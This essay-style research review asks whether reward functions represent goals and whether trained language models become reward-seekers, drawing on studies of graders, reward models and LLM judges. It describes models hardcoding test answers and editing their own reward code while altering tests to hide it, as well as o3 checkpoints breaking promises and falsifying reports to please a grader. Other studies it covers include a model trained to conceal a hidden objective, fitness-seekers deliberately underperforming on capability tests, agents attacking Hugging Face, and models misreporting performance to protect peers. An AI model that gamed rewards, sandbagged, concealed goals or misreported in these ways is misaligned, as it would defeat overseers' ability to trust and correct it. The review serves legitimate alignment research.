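The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a model of the world that couldn't track where it had already looked, so it expected worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the bird hadn't done recently in the same place. Shaping couldn't have helped, because it would have left the bird's mistaken plan unchanged.

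The designers wanted the bird to eat worms, but the best reward function mostly rewarded novelty. If we took it as a statement of their goal, we would be wrong. The mismatch was useful because of this bird's limitations. A learner with an accurate model and unlimited time could have done just as well with a reward only for eating.

### Mistaking means for ends

A mismatch can also be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses reward functions that give credit for a useful step as if it were valuable in itself. Its example has three abstract states, which we can illustrate with a woman who loves holidays and hates packing. A day of holiday is worth 20 to her, a day of packing −1 and an ordinary day 0. After each holiday, about 100 ordinary days pass before she can pack for the next one.

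The best plan is to pack for one day, go on holiday and repeat. Each cycle takes 102 days and earns 19, or about 0.19 a day. Suppose her AI assistant's reward function is right about everything except packing, which it scores as +1. Under this reward function, that plan earns 21 per cycle, or about 0.21 a day, while packing every day earns 1 a day. An assistant that maximised this reward would keep her packing forever, which by her own standards is the worst possible result, at −1 a day.

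Shaping would have avoided this, although it can also reward progress towards a goal. With shaping, she would have lost the credit for packing when she left for her holiday, or been penalised for each extra day she kept packing.

Engineers could easily infer the bad reward function from people's choices. If a woman chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy. People also think about what comes next, so they will often choose a day of packing over an ordinary day, but a common method assumes that they compare two short pieces of behaviour only by the rewards within them.

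The paper proves that if people judge each step by everything they expect to follow it, and engineers collect enough comparisons, the method learns the *value* of each state instead of its reward. In our example, if an ordinary day scores 0, a day of packing would score 18.6 and a day of holiday 19.8. The assistant would again choose endless packing.

The proof that a slight mix-up leads to the worst outcome covers only this example. The danger depends on the woman being unable to go on holiday often and able to keep packing indefinitely. A real learned reward function is also unlikely to be such a neat mixture of reward and value. But the example refutes the idea that rewarding useful steps can only help a learner finish the job.

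### Does a reward function represent a goal?

Alex Turner claims that in realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals. In his view, a utility function expresses how good outcomes are compared with each other, whereas reward reinforces the computations that led to it.

The theorems count against the broadest version of this claim. Once we fix the environment, the starting point and the discount factor, a Markov reward function ranks policies. If Alice chose the function because its ranking matched her preferences, it is natural to say that it represents her goal. Abel and colleagues similarly describe reward as a language in which Alice can express a task she may have thought of in different terms.

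But the other results mostly favour Turner. In the shaped corridor, the reward of −2 for reaching food doesn't measure how good food is. The bird's reward function ranked policies largely by novelty, which nobody involved wanted for its own sake. Rankings also depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both. So a reward function that expresses Alice's task in one environment may express a different task in another.

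We have another reason to doubt that the ranking matters much in training. Suppose one script checks a sorting program on a single list and another checks it on a thousand. The two scripts rank policies differently, because only the first gives full marks to a program that just returns "1, 2, 3". But if the model never writes a program that the scripts score differently, they will give it the same rewards and have the same effect on it, even if we read different goals into them.

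Turner is therefore right that a reward function doesn't represent a goal just by being a reward function. It represents a goal if somebody uses it to express one, and it can do this well or badly. This is compatible with what Turner says about reinforcement, because Alice's reason for choosing the numbers is separate from their effect on Bob.

### Ranking policies and having a goal

Even when we can read a reward function as a ranking, the mechanism that computes the reward may not rank anything. Suppose one model passes the test script on 90% of its attempts and another on 60%. Their expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, so the reward function ranks the first model higher. But the script only runs one program at a time and returns a 1 or a 0, without comparing models.

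Any device that produces numbers ranks policies in this sense. If we add up a thermometer's readings along every possible route for a journey, we can rank the routes from coldest to warmest, but the thermometer doesn't have the goal of sending travellers along the warmest one.

Even the direction of the ranking is set outside the script, in the training code. If the sign there is flipped, as in the earlier test for steering, the best policy is to write programs that fail. The script hasn't changed, so if it had the goal of getting programs to pass, it must still have that goal while it is used to train the model to write failing ones. It is simpler to say that the engineers had a goal, and that the script expressed it only as long as they treated a 1 as better than a 0.

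## Check whether the trained learner has taken reward as its goal

A model might have a goal even if the test script that trains it has none, just as a rat can look for salt although its salt circuit probably follows a fixed rule. The model's goal could be what the engineers intended when they wrote the script, reward itself, or something else.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example of a program trained on a video game with a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. During training, the goals "get the coin", "run right" and "get reward" would all have led to the same moves. Butlin's theory implies that such training can give a learner goals, but we can't tell from the theory which of the three this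 program has.

### What a single reward does to a policy

Developers often train language models with *policy gradient* methods, which let a model act and then adjust its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The simplest example has two actions, A and B. The policy stores a score for each, a and b, and picks A with probability

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Both scores start at 0, so the policy picks each action half the time. Suppose it picks A and the reward is 1. The update raises A's score by

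step size × reward × (1 − probability of A)

and, because there are only two actions, lowers B's score by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The scores are now 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of A has risen from 50% to about 52.5%. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability of A to about 47.5%.

Reward appears in this calculation only as a multiplier, and after the update the policy is still just two scores, neither of which represents reward. A language model has billions of weights, but reward enters its training in much the same way, by setting the direction and size of a change to them.

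This doesn't show that a policy can't come to aim at reward. The update makes whatever produced A more likely. If a language model chose A after working out that A would score well, the update also strengthens that kind of reasoning. If it chose A because the user had asked for it, the same reward of 1 strengthens its tendency to follow requests.

### Learners that consult a reward function

Some learners do use a reward function while choosing. Suppose we give the corridor rat a map and the reward function. On square 2, it works out that two steps right lead to food, worth 0.9 after discounting, and two steps left lead out of the door, worth nothing. If someone empties the dish and changes the reward function to match, this planner immediately stops setting out, whereas the original corridor learner set out again.

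Even a planner doesn't necessarily have the reward signal as its goal. Suppose the corridor also contains a button that makes the reward circuit send a signal of 100. A planner that scores imagined outcomes with its current reward function gives the button 0, because pressing it brings no food. A planner that scores them by the signal it expects to receive gives the button 100 and presses it. In a corridor without the button, the two planners would behave the same way.

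A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an essay about when training produces models that pursue reward, makes a similar distinction using the example of an AI whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The AI might seize control of its reward signal and set it to infinity, leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise forever, or suggest a good routine, as the user hoped. The commenter adds that tampering with reward doesn't require planning, because a policy that raised its own reward by accident would do so more often afterwards, until it did so reliably.

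### Turner's argument

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that training a policy-gradient learner is unlikely to produce a *reward optimiser*. He uses this term for an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. In his example, a person trains a robot to put away rubbish by pressing a reward button whenever something goes into the bin.

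1. The reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it.
2. Early in training, the robot has no thoughts about reward, so there are none to strengthen.
3. By the time the robot understands what the button does, it already has aims, and these concern rubbish.
4. The robot judges the plan of pressing the button by those aims. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying up, so it leaves the button alone.

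Step 4 resembles the reasoning of a person who avoids a drug *because* it would be so rewarding.

Turner also responded to two common arguments for the opposite conclusion. The first appeals to proofs that some learning algorithms eventually learn the policy that gets the most reward. These proofs assume that the learner explores enough to discover every source of reward. A person who explored that much would have tried every drug, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

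The other argument is that training selects for high reward, so it must produce learners that aim at high reward. Turner replied that natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes but didn't produce animals that aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever is correlated with it. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a red object, training favours the goal of reaching the red object as strongly as the goal of getting reward.

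This reply works well for a robot with one task. It is less convincing for a language model that learns to sort lists, prove theorems and write summaries, because these tasks have no red object in common. Working out what the grader will reward, however, is useful in all of them. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, though he pointed out that it would strengthen the rewarded activities just as much.

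The writer Gwern Branwen objected that the argument leaves out planners. A planner compares outcomes by their predicted reward, so its design makes reward the target, and a large network trained without explicit planning may learn to plan internally. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) looks for such implicit planning with methods that biologists use to study animals. Turner restricted his argument to learners that don't plan with a model, and accepted that an agent designed to search for the highest reward would seize the button. But a network that learns to plan could plan for something other than reward, such as reaching the bin.

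### Language models know about reward before training with it begins

Step 2 fails for language models because they first learn to predict huge amounts of text, including text about reward, graders and AI systems that pursue reward. By the time developers start rewarding a model, it can already produce the thought "the tests probably check only one list". If that thought leads to a program that passes, the training update makes the model more likely to produce the thought again.

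Turner acknowledged this in 2025 and withdrew that part of his argument. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, also because a model may have learned from its training text that clever AI systems pursue reward, and may then imitate them.

He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser unless developers set out to make one, and he has specified what would prove him wrong. Researchers would have to publish a result in which a system, across varied tasks, chose a higher reward more than 70% of the time over completing its task, without instructions or examples that taught it to. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

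### Gaming a test and aiming at the score

The tricks that language models often use to pass tests don't prove that the models have made reward their goal, though many people think they do. A model could stumble on a program that passes a test by just returning "1, 2, 3", and the policy-gradient update would then make that program more common even if the model never thought about reward. This is specification gaming, which Turner distinguishes from reward optimisation.

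A model can also think about its grader without gaming anything. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination.

| | Intended solution | Unintended solution |
|---|---|---|
| The model works out what will get a high reward | It considers hardcoding the test answers, expects a grader to catch this, and writes a proper program | It considers hardcoding the test answers, expects a higher reward, and does it |
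| The model doesn't think about reward | It writes a proper program because that is the task | In a racing game, a boat goes round in circles collecting points |

The model in the top left cell is the hardest to detect because it behaves well whenever it predicts that the grader will be careful, so its developers would see only a program that works as intended.

Tampering with the reward mechanism seems to be much rarer than hardcoding answers. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on tasks it could game, beginning with flattery and working up to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward, something it had never done in training. The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those trials, it also changed the tests that would have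 exposed the edit. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials.

The low rate fits Turner's prediction, but the comparison with the ordinary model suggests that practice at gaming can lead to tampering.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Reward-seeking* falls between specification gaming and Turner's reward optimisation. Højmark and colleagues define it as how much a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Their test is like the one with the mouse on the ice, except that they change which behaviour the model *believes* its grader rewards.

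Telling the model the graders' preferences in its prompt doesn't work well. A capable model may notice that it is being tested and do whatever it thinks the testers want. In one transcript, a model treated a stated grader preference as a trap and deliberately violated it. So Højmark and colleagues used *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model further on thousands of invented documents written as if some false claim were true. The documents included a screencast script that described graders' preferences and a transcript of a company meeting. None of them described AI models acting on these preferences, because the model might then have just copied that behaviour.

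The first beliefs concerned matters of style that nobody has a strong reason to care about. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with a loop or a compact expression called a list comprehension. If a model learns that its grader prefers comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, for instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions.

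The solution was to train two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader (G) prefers a feature f and another authority (D), such as users, prefers its opposite, ¬f. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is then

rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate of f (G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

Some invented percentages show how this works when f is the use of comprehensions:

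| What the model follows | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 70% | 30% | +40 points |
| Users | 30% | 70% | −40 points |
| Its own habits | 50% | 50% | 0 |

For most comparisons, the researchers used the difference in log-odds, because a difference in percentages can understate a change when the rate is already near 0% or 100%. In log-odds, a rise from 50% to 90% is the same size as a rise from 90% to about 98.8%, because each multiplies the odds by nine.

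They first checked the measure on models whose loyalties they knew. These were three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three. For example, the version trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the extra training may have been too weak to reverse this.

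A better check came from two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained separately, and which had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the version based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For the version based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood had already judged that the gpt-oss model had come to pursue reward more strongly. Since the invented documents never mentioned editing test files, the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

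### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, three matters of coding style and both directions of preference, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

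Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and European law, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, we would expect those gaps to have grown too. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but the evidence was mixed on tasks with an ethical dilemma and on longer programming exercises.

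The researchers also tested a higher-stakes belief by having some copies read documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. Others read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the copies broke this promise in order to finish the task.

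| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before this extra training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Training on documents about a grader that wanted the task finished therefore made little difference, as we would expect if the model already assumed this about its graders. Training on documents about a grader that wanted honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

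This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, but not of reward optimisation in Turner's sense. The model broke its promise to finish the task, whereas a reward optimiser would give up the task for the reward. In another transcript, which comes closer, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and a late checkpoint answered "4". Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

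The experiments also don't show why the model follows the grader. It might value a high score for its own sake, or it might expect a low score to lead developers to change its weights, which would stop it from pursuing whatever else it cares about. The grader gap is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter could try to convince the model that nobody would ever retrain it or act on its score. A model that valued the score for its own sake would still pursue it, while a model that wanted only to protect its other aims would have no reason to.

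A behavioural test can't show how the model represents the grader, but other research has looked inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of the grader during training. When researchers steered the model's activity away from this representation, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The two-number policy at the start of this section had no internal representation of the grader.

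It is unclear how general the o3 result is. All the evidence for an increase during training comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and reported that the effect didn't replicate. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to refine their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably.

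Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, nevertheless thinks that models now generally become reward-seekers. One of Meinke's examples is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had presumably never rewarded them for attacking Hugging Face, so they weren't just repeating a behaviour that had worked before. Meinke attributes the attack to the pursuit of high reward. If Meinke is right, the agents were reward-seekers, but they may not have valued the score for its own sake.

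### How reward-seeking could spread

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, propose that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. If they are right, training will make a model's existing reasoning about reward more common when that reasoning leads to such behaviour. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that the model believes will lead to a certain result. They mean only that this description helps to predict the model's decisions, much as in Dennett's intentional stance.

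We can calculate the effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task, and these attempts succeed 80% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time. Average success is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the covariance is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.64) = 0.032. If attempts multiply in proportion to their success, the share of attempts in which the model thinks about the grader rises by 0.032 / 0.64 = 0.05, from 20% to 25%.

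The reward function in this example depends only on success, not on what the model was thinking. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the same effect in a simulated policy. Reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It couldn't spread if no action had it to begin with, and Turner's robot was in the same position before it had any thoughts about reward.

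*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model of training across many environments, each with its own task and grader. In the model, the learner approaches each attempt either by reasoning about reward or by using a *local skill* suited to that environment. The outcome depends on how well each approach works at first, how quickly it improves with practice, and how much practice in one environment helps in others.

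In a single environment, reasoning about reward can beat a local skill if it starts out more successful and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if the two start level and it improves much faster. With many environments, it has a further advantage if practice at it carries over from one environment to another better than practice at local skills does. As an extreme case, suppose reasoning about reward carries over perfectly, local skills don't carry over at all, and the learner reasons about reward in 1% of 100,000 training attempts.

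| Number of environments | Practice at each local skill | Practice at reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| 10 | 9,900 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| 100 | 990 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| 1,000 | 99 attempts | 1,000 attempts |

As training becomes more varied, the local skills get less practice while reasoning about reward gets as much as before. A model that rarely thinks about reward at first can therefore still become a reward-seeker if its training is varied enough. In *Physics of RL*'s simulations, the rarer such reasoning was at the start, the more environments it needed to take over. The relationship was nearly linear on a log-log plot.

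The model assumes that improving at a local skill doesn't help a reward-seeker. This is unrealistic, because a learner can't satisfy a grader of sorting programs unless it can write a sorting program. Allowing for this would favor reward-seeking. But the model also ignores the extra computation needed to think about the grader. One commenter argues that if reward-seeking depends on local skills anyway, training may do better to improve those skills than to add reasoning about the grader.

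A more serious limitation is that approaches other than reward-seeking also work everywhere. The same commenter mentions arithmetic, and "do what the user asks" is even more general. The table would look the same if we replaced reasoning about reward with reasoning about what the user wants. Varied training favors general approaches over narrow ones, but it favors reward-seeking over helpfulness only where graders reward something other than what users asked for.

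In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They argue that developers need to know which pressures spread misaligned traits before they can address the root cause.

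A model's behavior before reinforcement learning also matters, because the strategies it tries first can determine what it ends up learning. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect. Suppose a model writes a proper sorting program 80% of the time, hardcodes the answer 15% of the time and fails the other 5%. The proper program and the hardcoded answer both get a reward of 1. If each strategy has its own score, which sets how likely the model is to use it, the average policy-gradient update raises the proper program's score more than five times as fast, because the model uses it more than five times as often. Under the same reward function, a model that began by hardcoding 80% of the time would shift toward hardcoding instead.

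### Fitness-seeking

Training could also favour general aims other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, the task it is now doing. The essay argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find related motivations plausible too, and that these bring different risks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* defines *fitness-seeking* as a family of misaligned motivations centred on performing well in training and evaluations.

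For example, a model's goal might be to be released to the public. During most of training, it would pursue high scores just as a reward-seeker would, because developers tend to release models that score well. The two would behave differently in a test of dangerous abilities, where a high score might prevent release.

| What the model aims at | The grader rewards a trick that users wouldn't want | A high score on a test of dangerous abilities would block the model's release |
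|---|---|---|
| Doing what users and developers intend | It avoids the trick | It shows its real abilities |
| A high score on the current task | It uses the trick | It tries to score as high as possible |
| Release to the public | It uses the trick if it expects high scores to lead to release | It deliberately does badly |

Højmark's experiments with users are like the middle column, so they can distinguish a model with the first aim from the others but may not distinguish the other two from each other. The paired-document method could be adapted to distinguish those two. One copy of a model would learn that developers release the highest-scoring models, and the other copy would learn that they release the lowest-scoring ones. If the model cared only about its score, both copies would try equally hard to score well.

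## Treat a grader that reasons as a separate case

A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader rewards, which can be what the grader wants only if the grader wants something. A test script doesn't, because it gives the same scores whatever effect those scores have on the model. But developers also use learned reward models, language models that reason before they score, and people as graders, and some of these may want something.

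We can apply the causal test of agency by asking whether a grader would change its scores if it learned that they affected the learner differently. Suppose a grader gives a chatbot high scores for friendly answers, and the chatbot starts to flatter its users. If the grader wanted users to get honest answers, it would lower its scores for friendliness once it found out about the flattery, whereas a grader that only followed a rule would keep giving the same scores.

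### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a number instead of text. To train it, they show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer each person prefers. The reward model scores both answers, and the standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the two scores into a prediction. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

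1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Whenever somebody picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's by an amount proportional to 0.73, the probability the model gave to A. Whenever somebody picks A, training moves the scores the other way by an amount proportional to 0.27. If 73 people in 100 pick A, the changes cancel, because 27 × 0.73 = 73 × 0.27, and the scores settle there.

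The model learns people's weaknesses in the same way. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the model ends up scoring the longer one about 0.4 higher, and a learner trained on these scores gets extra reward for padding.

Other biases come from pretraining rather than from the comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models and 27 positive versions of the question, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words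 about relationships higher. In 27 negative versions, such as asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The researchers found the same split in the underlying language models, before any training on comparisons. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

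Researchers usually call such biases preferences. The word fits in one sense, since the model is trained on people's preferences and ranks answers much as a person with preferences would. But a reward model that scores "Love" above "Freedom" does not act to make learners talk about love. Developers normally keep its weights fixed while it grades, and its input is only a question and an answer, with no information about the learner. In the flattery example, it would keep giving friendly answers high scores. Developers could collect new comparisons and retrain it, but then the developers, not the model, would have noticed the problem and responded.

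### A model trained to please reward models

A learner can treat a reward model's biases as wishes to satisfy, whether or not the reward model has wishes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do this. They further trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and score answers lower if they recommend seeing a doctor. One document was a food blogger's post about the chocolate bias that cited a nonexistent Oxford study.

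The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. They held back the other five, including a supposed liking for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself.

Reading the documents had little effect on how often the model exploited the biases. After the second stage of training, it exploited the 47 much more often, as expected, but it also exploited the five that nobody had trained it to exploit. When the researchers repeated the training without the documents, they saw much less of this behaviour. The model must therefore have been using what it had read about reward models.

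The model could also use new information. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor code blocks, then asked it about another article, on solar panels. The model sometimps put its answer in a needless code block. To check that it hadn't just become suggestible, they tried articles that attributed such preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians. By the end of training, the model followed the supposed preferences of reward models more often than those of the other groups.

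Marks and colleagues explain the result with a distinction from philosophy. The trained model was like a pupil who wants to write whatever the teacher likes, and who will switch to short essays on hearing that the teacher has tired of long ones. It was unlike a pupil who wants to write long essays, which happen to be what the teacher likes.

This is strong evidence that the learner had taken on a goal that refers to its grader, but not that reward models have goals. The reward in the experiment came from a simulation that rewarded the 47 biases and ignored the other five. When the learner ended a poem with a stanza about the poem, it was trying to score well with a reward model that existed only in the documents.

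Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B and a simpler method. They had another model count how many biases each answer exploited, paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, and trained Llama to favour the high-scoring answer in each pair. Llama also exploited the five held-out biases. Training only on high-scoring answers generalised less well, so the result depends partly on the training method.

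Both groups also trained their models to conceal the goal. Marks and colleagues presented their model to four teams of researchers and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, one within 90 minutes. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

### What language-model judges favour

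Unlike a reward model, a language-model judge reads instructions, which can include facts about the learner and what the scores are for, so it could in principle pass the causal test. Several recent studies have looked for signs of partiality in these judges.

Reasoning alone doesn't seem to change the scores much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the prompt, the rating scale, the model and the amount of reasoning. Less reasoning didn't make judges less accurate or more lenient, and the choice of model made the most difference.

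A judge's tendency to favour its own answers is the bias that sounds most like wanting something, but much of the evidence for it has another explanation. A judge that got a maths question wrong may also fail to recognise that its answer is wrong, so it may vote for that answer regardless of which model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. Some judges still showed a large bias. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B was 19 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers. Asking judges to reason first reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

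Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The models then scored one another's sets from 1 to 7. When the judges didn't know who had chosen a set, self-preference disappeared once the researchers had allowed for the quality of the sets and excluded two judges that barely varied their scores. When the sets were labelled, those labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, whoever had actually chosen them.

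A judge would behave like this if it wanted its own work to succeed, or if it had merely picked up a habit of speaking well of anything called "your own". An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling the judge that the lowest-scoring set wins.

Judges' biases also affect the models they train, sometimes in ways that make a judge seem to have a goal. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used language models to score answers against a list of criteria during reinforcement learning, and under several judges the learner's answers grew much longer. The extra length depended on how the learner was trained as well as on which judge was grading, so it doesn't by itself show that these judges want long answers. With one judge, answers averaged 2,930 characters when the researchers trained all of the learner's weights and 1,058 when they trained only a small added set, though the two learners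 scored almost the same (0.296 and 0.295).

### Telling a judge what its scores are for

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, came closer to the causal test. They had three judges label 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe, and varied only a short statement about the consequences of the scores. The table shows how often one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, labeled subtly harmful answers "unsafe" in two sets of about 150.

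| What the judge read about its scores | First set (HarmBench) | Second set (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| Models with low scores will be retrained | 26.0% | 33.3% |
| Models with low scores will be shut down | 30.8% | 28.4% |
| Models with high scores will go to millions of users | 23.3% | 37.2% |

The first column suggests leniency, and Gupta and colleagues found it in most of their comparisons on these two sets. But the leniency didn't vary sensibly with the stated consequences. A judge with the goal of protecting users should have been strictest when high scores would release a model to millions of them, yet this judge was most lenient then on the first set. On the second set, the same statement made it slightly stricter. Another judge, DeepSeek-V3, became harsher towards polite refusals to answer in a third set, calling 55% of them unsafe with no statement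 and between 59% and 66% with one. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the sets are small.

Gupta and colleagues suspect that training has given judges a habit of avoiding conflict, and that any mention of high stakes triggers it. They also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words about retraining, shutdown or release, and found none in 4,560 judgements. The judge could have considered the stakes without writing about them, but neither its scores nor its written reasoning is evidence of a plan.

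Hints that models grade strategically are stronger when a low score would get another model shut down or a person fired. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models protect other models from shutdown, in some cases by misreporting their performance. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* found about as much protection for a human employee who would be fired. Neither paper studied scores used to train a learner.

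No study seems to have tested whether judges change their scores during training to influence what a learner becomes. Researchers could test this by adapting the paired documents that Højmark and colleagues used on learners. One copy of a judge would read that training makes high-scoring answers more common, and another would read that it makes them rarer. Both would then grade the same answers with the same instructions. If the second copy reversed its scores, it would be using them to steer the learner. If both copies scored alike, the result would be harder to interpret, because a judge might want the learner to improve and still care more about scoring as instructed.

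Ordinary training wouldn't reveal the difference. A judge usually sees only one or a few answers and gets no information about how the learner is changing, so it would have little reason to adjust its scores even if it were willing to.

### People, and what reaches the learner

A person can easily pass the test. If a human grader hears that a chatbot has begun to flatter people, they may start marking its friendly answers down, like the teacher who gives a discouraged pupil 8 out of 10 for six correct answers. A grader who does this literally wants the chatbot to be honest. Another may only want to finish the batch, so we still have to find out what a particular grader wants, which may differ from what the developers want.

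| Grader | Would it change its scores if they began to shape the learner differently? | Can "the grader wants X" be literally true? |
|---|---|---|
| Test script | No | No |
| Learned reward model | No, unless developers retrain it | No |
| Language model that reasons before scoring | It could, but nobody seems to have tested this in training | Unknown |
| Person | Yes, if they find out and care | Yes |

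In the usual set-up, though, what a grader wants can affect the learner only through the scores. If all four graders gave the same scores to the same answers, the training algorithm would change the learner's weights in the same way. The calculation doesn't include a rater's hope that the chatbot will be honest, or the reasoning that a judge wrote before its score. In all four cases the score is a signal and has no goal, even if the grader has one.

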